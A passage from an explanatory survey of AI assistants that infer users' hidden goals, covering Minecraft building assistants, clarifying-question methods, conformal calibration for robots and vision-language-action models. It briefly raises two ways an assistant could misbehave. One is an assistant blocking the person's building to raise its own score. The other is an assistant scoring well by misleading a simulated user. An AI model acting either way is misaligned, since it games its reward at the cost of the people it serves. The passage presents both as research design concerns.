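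score = expected return + λ_r · u_r + λ_d · u_d + λ_q · u_q

where the u terms measure uncertainty about the reward, about how the world responds and about long-run value, and the λ terms set how much each counts.

In the first lava example, the direct route has an average value of 16 and a standard deviation of about 16.3, while the detour is worth 12. An optimistic planner adds half the standard deviation to get 24.2, so it favors crossing even more strongly than a planner that uses the average. A cautious planner subtracts the same amount to get 7.8, so it takes the detour.

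Optimism makes sense if the robot will make the trip many times and can survive a mistake. Suppose it has ten trips ahead and learns the value of lava by crossing it once. If lava is bad, the robot loses 16 points on the first trip and takes the detour from then on. If lava is harmless or good, it uses the direct route every time. The average total is 208, compared with 120 for always taking the detour. Now suppose bad lava destroys the robot, a loss of 500 points. The robot also loses the other nine trips, and the average total falls to about 5.

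A program can undo a mistake in a simulator by resetting the scene, and a video service does little harm by trying out a dull video. When a real robot arm makes a mistake, somebody may have to repair the gripper or clean up the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that broken hardware is tolerable in a laboratory, but a robot in the outside world often has to get the details right the first time.

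UBP2 was tested in simulation, where a failed attempt can't damage a real robot. The system learned ten manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer and using a hammer, with a million steps of practice on each. The simulator's true reward supplied the judge's answers. Averaged over the tasks and the course of training, UBP2 succeeded 76.1% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a version without any optimism. Nabail and colleagues present fast learning as an advantage where practice is costly or risky, and fewer attempts would mean less wear on a real robot. But optimism also steers those attempts towards situations where the models' predictions are least certain, and the tests measured only success, not damage.

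Removing the reward bonus from the planner lowered the average only from 76.1% to 75.5%. UBP2 also uses uncertainty about the reward to choose which pairs of movements to show the judge, favouring pairs that look both promising and uncertain. Without this selection, the average dropped to 69.3%. The pairs come from movements the robot has already made, so asking about them puts no hardware at risk. A physical robot might therefore choose its questions optimistically while still planning its movements with caution, although Nabail and colleagues did not test that combination.

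## A building assistant in Minecraft with unknown blueprints

Many of the planners described so far chose among a short list of goals, such as three objects on a table. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. They put the number of possible plans at more than 10⁴⁰⁰, which is too many to list, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier assistance games.

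The game takes place on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, the person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. A correct placement or removal scores 1 and an incorrect one −1, and both players receive the combined score. The goal θ is the finished house, taken from a set that people designed freely in an earlier study. The researchers kept some of these houses out of training and tested the assistant only on those.

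Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the plan. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out no matter what the house will look like. But the final decorations depend on details that the assistant can learn only by watching her.

### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

With a fixed model of the person, the game becomes a POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that lets a policy act and then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. They started with a history-conditioned policy, a recurrent network that trained with a simulated builder. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but without the plan it gave the simulated builder no help.

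Laidlaw and colleagues believe PPO failed because it had to learn both to predict the house and to act on that prediction from a single noisy reward. Suppose the assistant thinks a location has a 60% chance of needing stone and a 40% chance of needing to stay empty. Placing a stone there gains 0.2 on average, but each attempt scores either 1 or −1. The assistant needs about 24 attempts before the typical error in its average score is as small as that gain. The reward also includes the score for the builder's own blocks, which the assistant can influence only indirectly, and a game can last 1,500 steps. Early in training most guesses are wrong, so the policy mainly learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points, and it settles into building almost nothing.

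The researchers removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. These changes helped a little, and the resulting policy built 7.2% of the house. The researchers warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks no longer solves the assistance game, since the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

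Training PPO's network to predict the finished house as an extra task reduced the best version's contribution from 7.2% to 2.8%. Predicting the goal did not help when the program had no procedure for using the prediction to choose actions.

### Four predictions and a search

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, supplies that procedure. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search, a program that simulates possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and the score. A building assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will score, so AssistanceZero's network predicts both. It reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

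- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total future reward, called the value
- a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

The third output is the belief about the goal, given as a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations. This takes 11,000 numbers instead of a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. If a location has a 60% probability of stone and a 40% probability of air, the program can calculate that placing stone there is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. PPO would have to estimate this from repeated attempts.

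To choose an action, the program simulates the next part of the game many times. Each simulation has five steps:

1. Start from the current history h and pick the assistant action a with the highest score Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average result of a in earlier simulations, π is its probability under the first output, N(h) is the number of simulated choices at this point so far, N(h, a) is how many of them were a, and c sets how much to explore.
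2. Draw the person's action from the fourth output.
3. Work out the new state of the building, and average the reward over the predicted houses.
4. Repeat these steps until the simulation reaches a history that the search has not visited before, then run the network on it.
5. Add the network's value estimate to the rewards along the way, and update the averages for the actions that led there.

The formula in the first step balances promising actions against those the program has rarely tried. Suppose the program has made 16 choices at this point, placing a stone 12 times and moving left four times. Placing a stone has an average result of 0.6 and a probability of 0.2, while moving left has an average result of 0.4 and a probability of 0.6. With c = 1, placing a stone scores 0.66 and moving left scores 0.88, so the program tries moving left next. After the simulations, it favours the actions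 it has tried most often.

The network predicts the house again after each simulated action by the person. The search can therefore credit the assistant for an action that leads to an informative response, which Fern and colleagues' shortcut score and hindsight optimization cannot do.

Training alternates between playing many games with the simulated builder and updating the network. During play, the program runs 100 simulations for every decision. The update then moves the network's action probabilities towards the search's choices, its value estimate towards the reward that followed, and its predictions of the plan and the builder's moves towards the actual ones. A fifth term in the training objective keeps the predicted house from drifting towards the most recent plans. The improved network makes the search better, and the better search gives the network better examples to learn from.

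Predicting each location separately loses some information. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, every location in it has a 50% probability of each material. The probabilities would be the same if the person mixed the two at random. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) shows that a planner given only these separate probabilities must treat the two situations alike. AssistanceZero partly avoids the problem because its action and value outputs depend on the whole history, so after the person places one wooden block, the network can predict wood for the rest of the wall. Minecraft houses also suit this method because the game scores each block separately. A bridge that was worthless until complete would be harder to plan.

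### Switching off the search

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with the same simulated builder, which imitated human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
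| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero reduced the builder's placing and breaking by 21%, and the pair completed more of the house. More surprisingly, the program helps just as much without the search (last row). It then takes its actions directly from the network's first output, without simulating the person's replies or averaging rewards over possible houses.

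The remaining network is a single history-conditioned policy, the same kind of design as the PPO assistant that built nothing, but it was trained differently. During training, the program compared actions using a belief about the goal, and the network learned to reproduce the results. The Google video ranker described earlier similarly kept the benefit of exploration after the exploring had stopped. Memory was essential to the Minecraft policy. In a smaller test, AssistanceZero built 25.2% of the house with memory and −0.6% without it, where the negative figure means its mistakes slightly outweighed its help.

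The comparison supports using belief planning to train a policy when the designer has a good simulator of the user. It is weaker evidence that planning is useless once the policy is deployed. The tests used only 20 simulations per decision, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time, so a deeper search might have helped. The tests also used the same simulated builder as training. Search might have helped with a builder who behaved differently, although it would still have relied on predictions learned from the simulated one.

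Even with the search switched off, the policy's memory may contain something close to a belief about the house. The policy shares most of its layers with the output that predicts the house, and the language models trained to recommend flights also contained something close to a belief.

The published settings imply that AssistanceZero also trained for more steps than PPO, about 8.2 million compared with 4.9 million, and it ran 100 simulations at each step. Switching off the search shows that the extra computation during the test did not produce AssistanceZero's lead, but it doesn't separate the benefit of planning from that of the extra computation during training. More training might not have helped PPO, though, because its policy had learned to avoid building.

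### Choosing a simulated builder

All these assistants learned from a simulated person, so their usefulness depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the builder. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible. Three imitated recorded human players: one learned from games in which people built alone, one from games in which they had a human helper, and one from both. The last three added a tree search to these imitators, a method called piKL, so that the simulated builder acted like a person but also worked towards the plan.

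The table compares four of the models with people. The prediction error measures how badly each model predicted the actions of people building alone. The other columns show how much of the house each had completed after a given time.

| Builder | Prediction error | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
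| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search, all games | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The efficient builders were far too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. The pure imitators predicted single actions well, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind. Adding a search to the imitators corrected their pace with little loss of accuracy. The pace matched people's partly because the researchers tuned how strongly the search influenced the builder. It completed 39% of the house in three minutes with a stronger influence and 21% with a weaker one.

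They then trained an assistant with each builder and tested each assistant with all eight builders. The assistants trained with imitation and search generally did best, and those trained with the efficient builders did worst, much as in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*.

The human data came from only 18 games by five people, and an experienced player helped in half of the games. The simulated builder's search also assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so the builder doesn't plan moves to teach the assistant about the house. The builder may keep some cooperative habits from the recorded games with a helper, but otherwise this training method leaves out the teaching that a full assistance game allows.

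### Learning from people's examples instead

In the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the builder that combined imitation of all the games with a search. They tested AssistanceZero against two assistants that learned by imitation, much as language models do. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plans. It acted when it was confident in its prediction, like a code-completion program. The second started from this network and then learned to copy the human helper in the recorded games, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

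The simulated builder working alone took 245 actions and completed 90.0% of the house. With the predictive assistant, the builder took 240 actions and the assistant built 2.3% of the house. With the fine-tuned assistant, the builder took 241 actions and the assistant built 2.9%. With AssistanceZero, the builder took 179 actions and the assistant built 26.0%.

The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned assistant, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain its poor result. But it had few examples to learn from, since a helper took part in only nine recorded games. AssistanceZero could practise for millions of steps with a simulator that had access to the true plan and scored every block. The result shows the value of turning a little human data into a simulator and planning with it, but not how well imitation would work with thousands of hours of expert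 help.

Laidlaw and colleagues also did not fully compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method they hope assistance games can replace. In RLHF, people judge a system's responses, and the system learns to produce responses they would rate highly. The researchers argue that RLHF is hard to apply to the game because more than half of a typical assistant's actions are movements, and a judge can hardly say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. They also point out that fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to the results of RLHF. Even so, the experiment does not show whether AssistanceZero would beat an assistant trained on people's ratings of longer stretches of play.

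### Sixteen people build houses

Laidlaw and colleagues tested with sixteen people whether the assistant's skill with simulated builders carried over to humans. According to their project page, each participant had a different house to build, shown in the game as a transparent blueprint. After building it once for practice, participants built it four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant and with an experienced human player. None of the helpers had seen the houses before. Participants didn't know which helper they had, and the researchers balanced the order of the conditions because people might get faster with repetition.

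Participants rated each helper's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1 (±0.4), the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 (±0.3) and the human expert 4.0 (±0.5), where the ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone.

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one game, it built the stone walls one block too high. When the participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. In another, it watched a participant start a roof and continued it while she worked elsewhere. A single correction changed many later actions, although no programmer had written a rule for roofs or walls.

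The test suited the method in that participants had an exact blueprint that stayed the same, and the assistant's training used the right rule for scoring any house. Someone designing her own house might change her mind halfway through, or not know what she wanted until she saw it. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source demonstration with the same basic setup, in which an assistant learns from a player's actions in Minecraft.

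### Simulated users for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. A language model, perhaps trained further on real conversations, would play a user with a hidden task, and another model, given the task, would judge the result. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested a similar arrangement and found that the further training on real conversations was the deciding factor. They trained copies of one small language model with different simulated users, keeping the judges and the training method the same. The judges had access to the user's intent, but the assistant did not.

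In a test with 283 people on writing tasks, participants preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing language model as the simulated user to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time when the simulated user had learned from real users' messages.

In tests with the role-playing simulated user, the assistant trained with that user scored 88.5 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training. With the simulated user based on real messages, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger model trained on real messages did. The experiment supports Laidlaw and colleagues' concern about user models, but it doesn't test AssistanceZero's method of planning because Suh and colleagues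 used no explicit belief or search.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that using rewards from the simulated user instead of a separate judge produced better assistants with much less computation. But Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a judge who knew the task so that an assistant could not score well by misleading the user. A reward based on the simulated user's reaction might weaken that protection.

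Strategies learned with an imperfect simulated user can still work with people. They did in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), although real participants answered fewer questions than the simulation's impatience rule predicted. *Q-OIL* (2026) found larger discrepancies when eight people supervised a simulated robot. Contrary to the assumptions in earlier models of human supervisors, the participants stepped in when progress seemed slow, and their corrections were often imperfect.

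### Keeping several goals while the assistant runs

AssistanceZero worked without a search because its policy had already learned which actions suited an uncertain goal. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to watch someone doing household tasks in a simulator and list several possible goals with probabilities. A separate planner then used the list to decide how to help.

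The training needs no record of people's true goals. The language model earns a reward of

Σ_i q_i · log(p_i / q_i)

where q_i is the probability it gives to goal i, and p_i is that goal's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed actions under it. Suppose two goals have p values of 0.3 and 0.1. The reward is highest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, exactly as Bayes' rule would. This reward is −0.92, compared with −1.20 for putting all the probability on the first goal. Dividing by q_i inside the logarithm is what rewards the model for keeping alternatives. Without it, putting everything on the likelier goal would score highest.

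With this training, the assistant helped a simulated person finish household tasks 19.1% faster. The gain fell to 10.3% when the language model produced only its best guess, and to 5.2% without the term that encourages alternatives. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first drop to committing to one goal too early, when the person's first few actions still fit several. Part of that drop could instead come from using about a third less computation to produce one goal.

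This result is compatible with the Minecraft result. The household planner chooses actions based on the goals it receives, so it cannot hedge if it receives only one. AssistanceZero's policy chooses actions based on the history, and it learned to hedge during training. Keeping a list of goals takes computation at every step, but it lets a designer replace the planner without retraining the language model and inspect the goals the assistant has inferred.

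Twelve people also tried the household assistant in the simulator. It made them 19.7% faster with its trained language model, compared with 2.6% with the same model before training. Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger commercial model, made them 23.4% faster when it supplied the goals to the same planner, but the difference from the trained model was not statistically significant.

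## Household assistants that decide whether to ask

Someone who tells a household robot to make breakfast leaves out most of what she wants. The robot could infer the rest by watching her, as the Minecraft assistant does, but if it can talk, it could also ask. But questions take up her time, and some answers would make no difference to the breakfast. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called REVOIR that estimates whether a question is worth asking. REVOIR represents its belief about the user's goal as a short list of written descriptions, each with a weight.

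REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game with a fixed user model, which turns the game into a POMDP. Existing POMDP solvers can't handle goals and replies in ordinary language, so REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead and uses a language model for each part of the calculation.

### An omelette and coffee

Suppose the user asks for an omelette and coffee. She may or may not eat dairy products, and she may prefer espresso or filter coffee. The kitchen has an espresso machine but nothing for making filter coffee. A simplified version of REVOIR's procedure has five steps:

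1. The language model writes down intents that fit the request. Here there are four: each answer about dairy combined with each kind of coffee.
2. It scores each intent from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program divides each score by the total. If the two intents with dairy score 7 each and the two without score 3 each, the probability that she eats dairy is 14/20, or 0.7.
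3. The model writes a plan for the breakfast and rates it under each intent. The weighted average of these ratings is the value of acting now.
4. The model writes some candidate questions. For each one, it plays a user with each intent, writes her likely answer, updates the weights and plans again. The average rating of the new plans is the value of asking.
5. The program asks the best question if its value, minus the cost of asking, is higher than the value of acting now.

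The ratings below are the share of her preferences that each plan would satisfy.

| Plan | She eats dairy (0.7) | She avoids dairy (0.3) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter in the pan, milk in the coffee | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Oil in the pan, black coffee | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

If the robot acts immediately, it should use butter and milk, for an expected rating of 0.69. If it first asks whether she eats dairy, it can choose the better plan for either answer, for an expected rating of 0.9. It should ask if doing so lowers the rating by less than 0.21. Asking which coffee she prefers would not raise the expected rating, because the robot will make espresso whatever she says.

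An assistant that asks whatever most reduces its uncertainty would choose the coffee question. Her taste in coffee is a 50–50 guess, so the answer removes one bit of uncertainty, compared with 0.88 bits for the dairy question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built such an assistant, REIGN, by replacing the rating of the plan with a measure of how certain the assistant is in its belief.

REVOIR's weights come from the language model's stated scores. An alternative is to use the probabilities that a language model assigns to pieces of text, but these also change with typing errors and length. The stated scores are not guaranteed to behave like true probabilities either.

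### Two questions instead of ten

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a set of breakfast tasks in a simulated, text-only house. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) provides written preferences for 16 imaginary users, each played by a language model. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. The score is the percentage of applicable preferences that the assistant satisfies. If the assistant doesn't make the toast, every preference about toast counts as violated.

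Patel and colleagues also trained a policy to ask questions. A teacher copy of the language model is given the user's preferences and demonstrates the action at each step. A student copy isn't given them, so it can't infer why the teacher adds almonds to the cereal. It therefore generates a question that might have helped, such as which toppings the user likes. The question can be added to the training data if it raises the student's predicted probability of the teacher's action. The trained policy asks and acts based on the interaction history, without an explicit belief, so ADAPT is a rare direct comparison between the two designs. Both designs used Llama-3.1-70B.

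In the table, "familiar" users are those whose data the designers used for training or as examples.

| Assistant | Familiar users: satisfied | Questions | New users: satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, free to ask | 34.7% | 2.3 | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 9.8 | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 22.2 | 50.8% | 22.4 |
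| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 2.0 | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 2.1 | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Sees the preferences | 65.5% | 0 | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more of the preferences than the fine-tuned policy, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than the assistant that asked before every action. That assistant wasted some questions on facts it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. Even the assistant that could see the preferences satisfied only 65.5% of them, because it sometimes left out steps such as buttering the toast.

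The examples are the familiar users' complete preference lists, which REVOIR's language model reads when it proposes and scores preferences. In the tests with familiar users, these examples include the list of the user REVOIR is serving, so the 56.0% for new users is the fairer figure. Without examples, REVOIR's lead over the fine-tuned policy shrinks to about seven points, and REVOIR roughly matches the assistant that always asks.

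REVOIR's performance depended as much on how it represented its belief as on how it decided whether to ask. The version in the table lists 16 possible preferences and gives each its own probability, much as the Minecraft assistant predicts each block separately. Another version uses the same decision rule but keeps six complete preference profiles. Without examples, this version satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about as many as the untrained model.

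Two answers are also unlikely to settle five or six preferences, so part of REVOIR's gain probably comes from the list itself, which the planner reads before it cooks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not include a version that kept the list but asked no questions, which would show how large that part is.

The difference in the number of questions partly reflects what each system was designed to do. Patel and colleagues gave their policy no penalty for asking, and they note that it asks more than it needs to. REVOIR had a penalty of only 0.0005 per question, but it stops asking as soon as it expects no further gain. The other assistants could ask at any time, but REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started to cook, so it could not discover that the oat milk had run out and then ask what to use instead.

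### When a correction is cheaper than a question

The simulated users in the breakfast test answered questions but never corrected the assistant's work. To study corrections, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a collection of ambiguous factual questions, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has several answers because the story has been filmed several times with different actors. A language model again simulated the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the conversation ended after the assistant's first answer. In the other, the user could correct a wrong answer and let the assistant try again.

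When the first answer was final, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.495 by answering immediately. With REVOIR, it scored 0.537 after an average of 1.9 questions, and 0.553 after 5.6 questions when the user would tolerate longer messages. REIGN asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. These gains are modest, since a model that was told the right answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619. One competing method scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564. It generated 20 responses at each step, took a vote on whether to ask, and picked the best response on the winning side.

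Allowing corrections roughly halved the number of questions REVOIR asked. With the tightest limit on message length, REVOIR asked 1.0 questions per conversation instead of 1.9, but users also made 1.25 corrections, so the total number of clarifications rose slightly. With the loosest limit, the total fell from 5.6 to 3.9. REIGN, which assigns value to certainty about the user's intent whether or not it improves the answer, asked slightly more questions when users could correct it, 2.2 instead of 2.0 with the tightest limit.

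A variation on the breakfast example shows why corrections make questions less useful. Suppose the user wants only a written recipe, and the assistant is again 70% sure that she eats dairy. If it asks first, it can expect 0.9 minus the cost of the question. If it writes the recipe with butter, there is a 30% chance that she will have to correct it, after which it also reaches 0.9:

value of asking = 0.9 − q

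value of acting = 0.9 − 0.3c

where q is the cost of a question and c the cost of a correction. Asking first is better only if a correction costs more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as much as a question. For a recipe, both take her one short sentence. If each costs 0.05, asking is worth 0.85 and acting is worth 0.885, so the assistant should write the recipe and wait for her reaction.

If a robot has already cooked the omelette, a correction means throwing it away, cleaning the pan and waiting for another one. Suppose this reduces the value of the outcome by 0.4. Acting first is then worth 0.78, so the robot should ask. Some physical mistakes are worse because they can't be undone, such as causing an allergic reaction or breaking a glass.

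Reversibility matters more than whether the assistant is a program or a robot. A robot that puts a cup in the wrong cupboard can easily move it, while a program may do something that is hard to undo. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks her bank's chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to use her credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot immediately pays from her current account, which leaves her with overdraft fees. A program can usually show the user a draft to correct before it acts, however. A robot could also describe its plan first, but it can't undo a step such as cracking eggs.

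Like a slate, a text answer can cover several possible meanings or goals at once. In the same tests, the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed the actors from every version of the film. With some reasoning before it answered, it outscored all the methods that asked questions, although the scoring did not penalise long answers.

### Reasoning longer, asking less

Reasoning at length before responding may not help a language model notice when a request is ambiguous. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model whose users can set how much it reasons. The model had no explicit belief and chose whether to ask or answer. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. The researchers found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose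 a better answer rather than to consider whether they have understood the question.

All of these experiments used simulated users. As a check, nine people read some of the recorded conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but accepted ten of the 18 answers it had rejected. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated ones did. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real users an important next step.

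### The computing cost of a decision

REVOIR needs much more computation than a policy that just writes its next message. For the factual questions, it simulated 25 answers at each turn, one for each combination of five possible intents and five candidate questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, it used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write), compared with 2,600 for a model that reasoned briefly and then asked or answered. The method that generated 20 responses at each step used 73,900.

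Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do not say whether these figures are for a whole conversation or a single decision. The figures rise almost in proportion to the number of turns, which suggests they cover whole conversations. If so, REVOIR used about 3,500 tokens per decision and the simpler model about 540. But 3,500 tokens would leave only 140 for each simulated answer and everything the program calculates from it, so the table may not count all the work.

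The paper gives no token count for the breakfast tasks, but its settings allow a rough estimate of the number of calls to the language model. The program considers three questions and simulates four answers to each. Each answer takes 20 calls: one to simulate it, 16 to score preferences one by one, and three to write a plan, predict the result and judge it. Choosing one question therefore takes 240 calls across the 12 answers.

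This calculation takes too long for a video feed that has to respond in half a second, but it is more practical for a robot that will spend ten minutes cooking. The robot can plan this way only before it starts, because the calculation is far too slow for controlling the arm while it moves.

### Asking whenever several options remain

With an older method, a robot decides when to ask without estimating how useful an answer would be. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

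A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five lettered options, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. These confidences may be too high or too low. KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases with known answers to decide how many options to keep.

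Suppose the designer wants the robot to succeed in 85% of tasks and has 400 example situations, each with the correct option marked. For each example, the program subtracts the model's confidence in the correct option from 1. It sorts the 400 results from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, since 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. If the 341st result is 0.8, the robot will keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks the user to choose. If the confidences are 0.85 and 0.1, it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts without asking.

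If new situations resemble the examples and people answer correctly, the robot will succeed at about the chosen rate even if the language model is badly calibrated. REVOIR offers no such guarantee. Ren and colleagues extend their guarantee to tasks with several steps by using the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. They tested KnowNo in simulation and on real robots, with ambiguities about positions, numbers and people's preferences. It met the chosen success rates with 10–24% less human help than the comparison methods.

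But the guarantee treats every failure equally. With confidences of 0.85 and 0.1, the robot acts without asking, whether a mistake would mean cold soup or a fire. It may also ask about two bowls that would serve equally well, although Ren and colleagues describe an extension for tasks with several acceptable options. A designer could require a higher success rate for dangerous tasks, but the robot would then ask more often about harmless choices too. REVOIR can distinguish these cases because it rates each plan's outcome, provided its ratings reflect how bad a fire would be. Patel and colleagues add that KnowNo isn't designed for long tasks and has difficulty separating uncertainty about the right action from uncertainty about the user's preferences.

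Several later systems use the same kind of calibration. *CoFineLLM* (2025) follows KnowNo's procedure at each step of a longer mission and also fine-tunes the language model. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates a model that looks at images and checks a robot's proposed actions. Its scoring penalises omitting any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all the plausible ones instead of guessing what the user left unsaid.

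In surgery, a wrong movement is far worse than an unnecessary question. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) describes a system that compares each instruction with 120 earlier pairs of instructions and images. It estimates separately how well the new instruction fits the ambiguous examples and the clear ones. The system asks the surgeon for feedback unless the instruction counts as clear.

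A set with one option can still be wrong. *DROM* (2026) describes a robot that matches each request to one of its skills. If exactly one skill remains after calibration, the robot accepts it, and otherwise a language model interprets the request. Some requests needed several skills in sequence, and for 20% of those the set contained only one skill. The system treated these requests as certain although no single skill could fulfil them, just as no option on the list was right for the subscriber who wanted a documentary.

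### Using the answers

Asking helps only if the assistant can use the reply. Sikes and Sreedharan tested this with language models on 500 artificial planning problems, such as stacking blocks or directing exploration vehicles. In each one, a simulated person had told the robot only some of her goals and held false beliefs about the robot's situation. The models had to name all her goals from her plan and from descriptions of the situation as she and the robot each saw it.

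In the first experiment, none of the four models asked a question. This is weak evidence about how they would behave in conversation, because they were instructed to name the goals immediately. The best result came from Qwen3.5-27B on the vehicle problems, where it named exactly the right goals 52% of the time. In most other cases the models did much worse.

In the second experiment, three of the models were instructed to ask questions, and another language model that knew the goals answered them. With otherwise identical instructions, Gemma-4-26B's success rate on the block problems rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's on the vehicle problems fell from 52% to 37%. The share of Qwen's responses that added goals the person did not have rose from 11% to 36% on average after it read the answers.

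The model playing the person sometimes answered with false statements about the problem. At other times it listed all the goals, which left nothing to infer. REVOIR was tested with a milder difficulty, in which a fifth of the simulated user's replies were uninformative but not false, such as "Just go with your best guess". It still gave the most accurate answers of the methods compared when the first answer was final.

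## Robots run by one trained policy

A cooking robot can spend minutes deciding what to make, but while its hand moves towards an egg it needs new motor commands many times a second. Several recent robots get these commands from a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. The model is a single trained policy with no explicit list of goals and no user model. Robots run by such policies now fold shirts and load dishwashers, which none of the goal-planning robots described so far attempted.

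### From camera images to motor commands

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. It produces movements in a loop:

1. A vision-language model, which Google had already trained on images and text, processes pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt. The prompt gives the task, such as "peel vegetables", and the next step, such as "pick up the peeler".
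2. A smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into the next 50 motor commands, using the larger network's internal activity.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these commands.
4. The model takes in new images and computes another 50.

Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of

log π(next commands | recent observations, prompt)

over a large set of recordings. The network therefore learns to assign a high probability to movements that followed similar images and prompts.

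Training a policy on demonstrations requires a designer to specify much less than belief planning does. To fold shirts by belief planning, as Javdani and colleagues' arm picked up cups, a program would need a cost function covering every state of a crumpled shirt and every way a user might want it folded. Nobody knows how to write that function. Ai and colleagues note that even the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt is hard to describe. A person who folds shirts by remote control doesn't have to describe any of this, because her movements already reflect it.

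The instructions can also be added after the actions are recorded. For *Helix*, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, Figure recorded about 500 hours of people operating robots remotely. A second model then generated, for each clip, the instruction that would have produced the action. This labeling method takes little human labor, but it treats whatever the operator did as what the user wanted, so the data includes no cases where a user gave the same instruction and was disappointed with the result.

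### What the developers have measured

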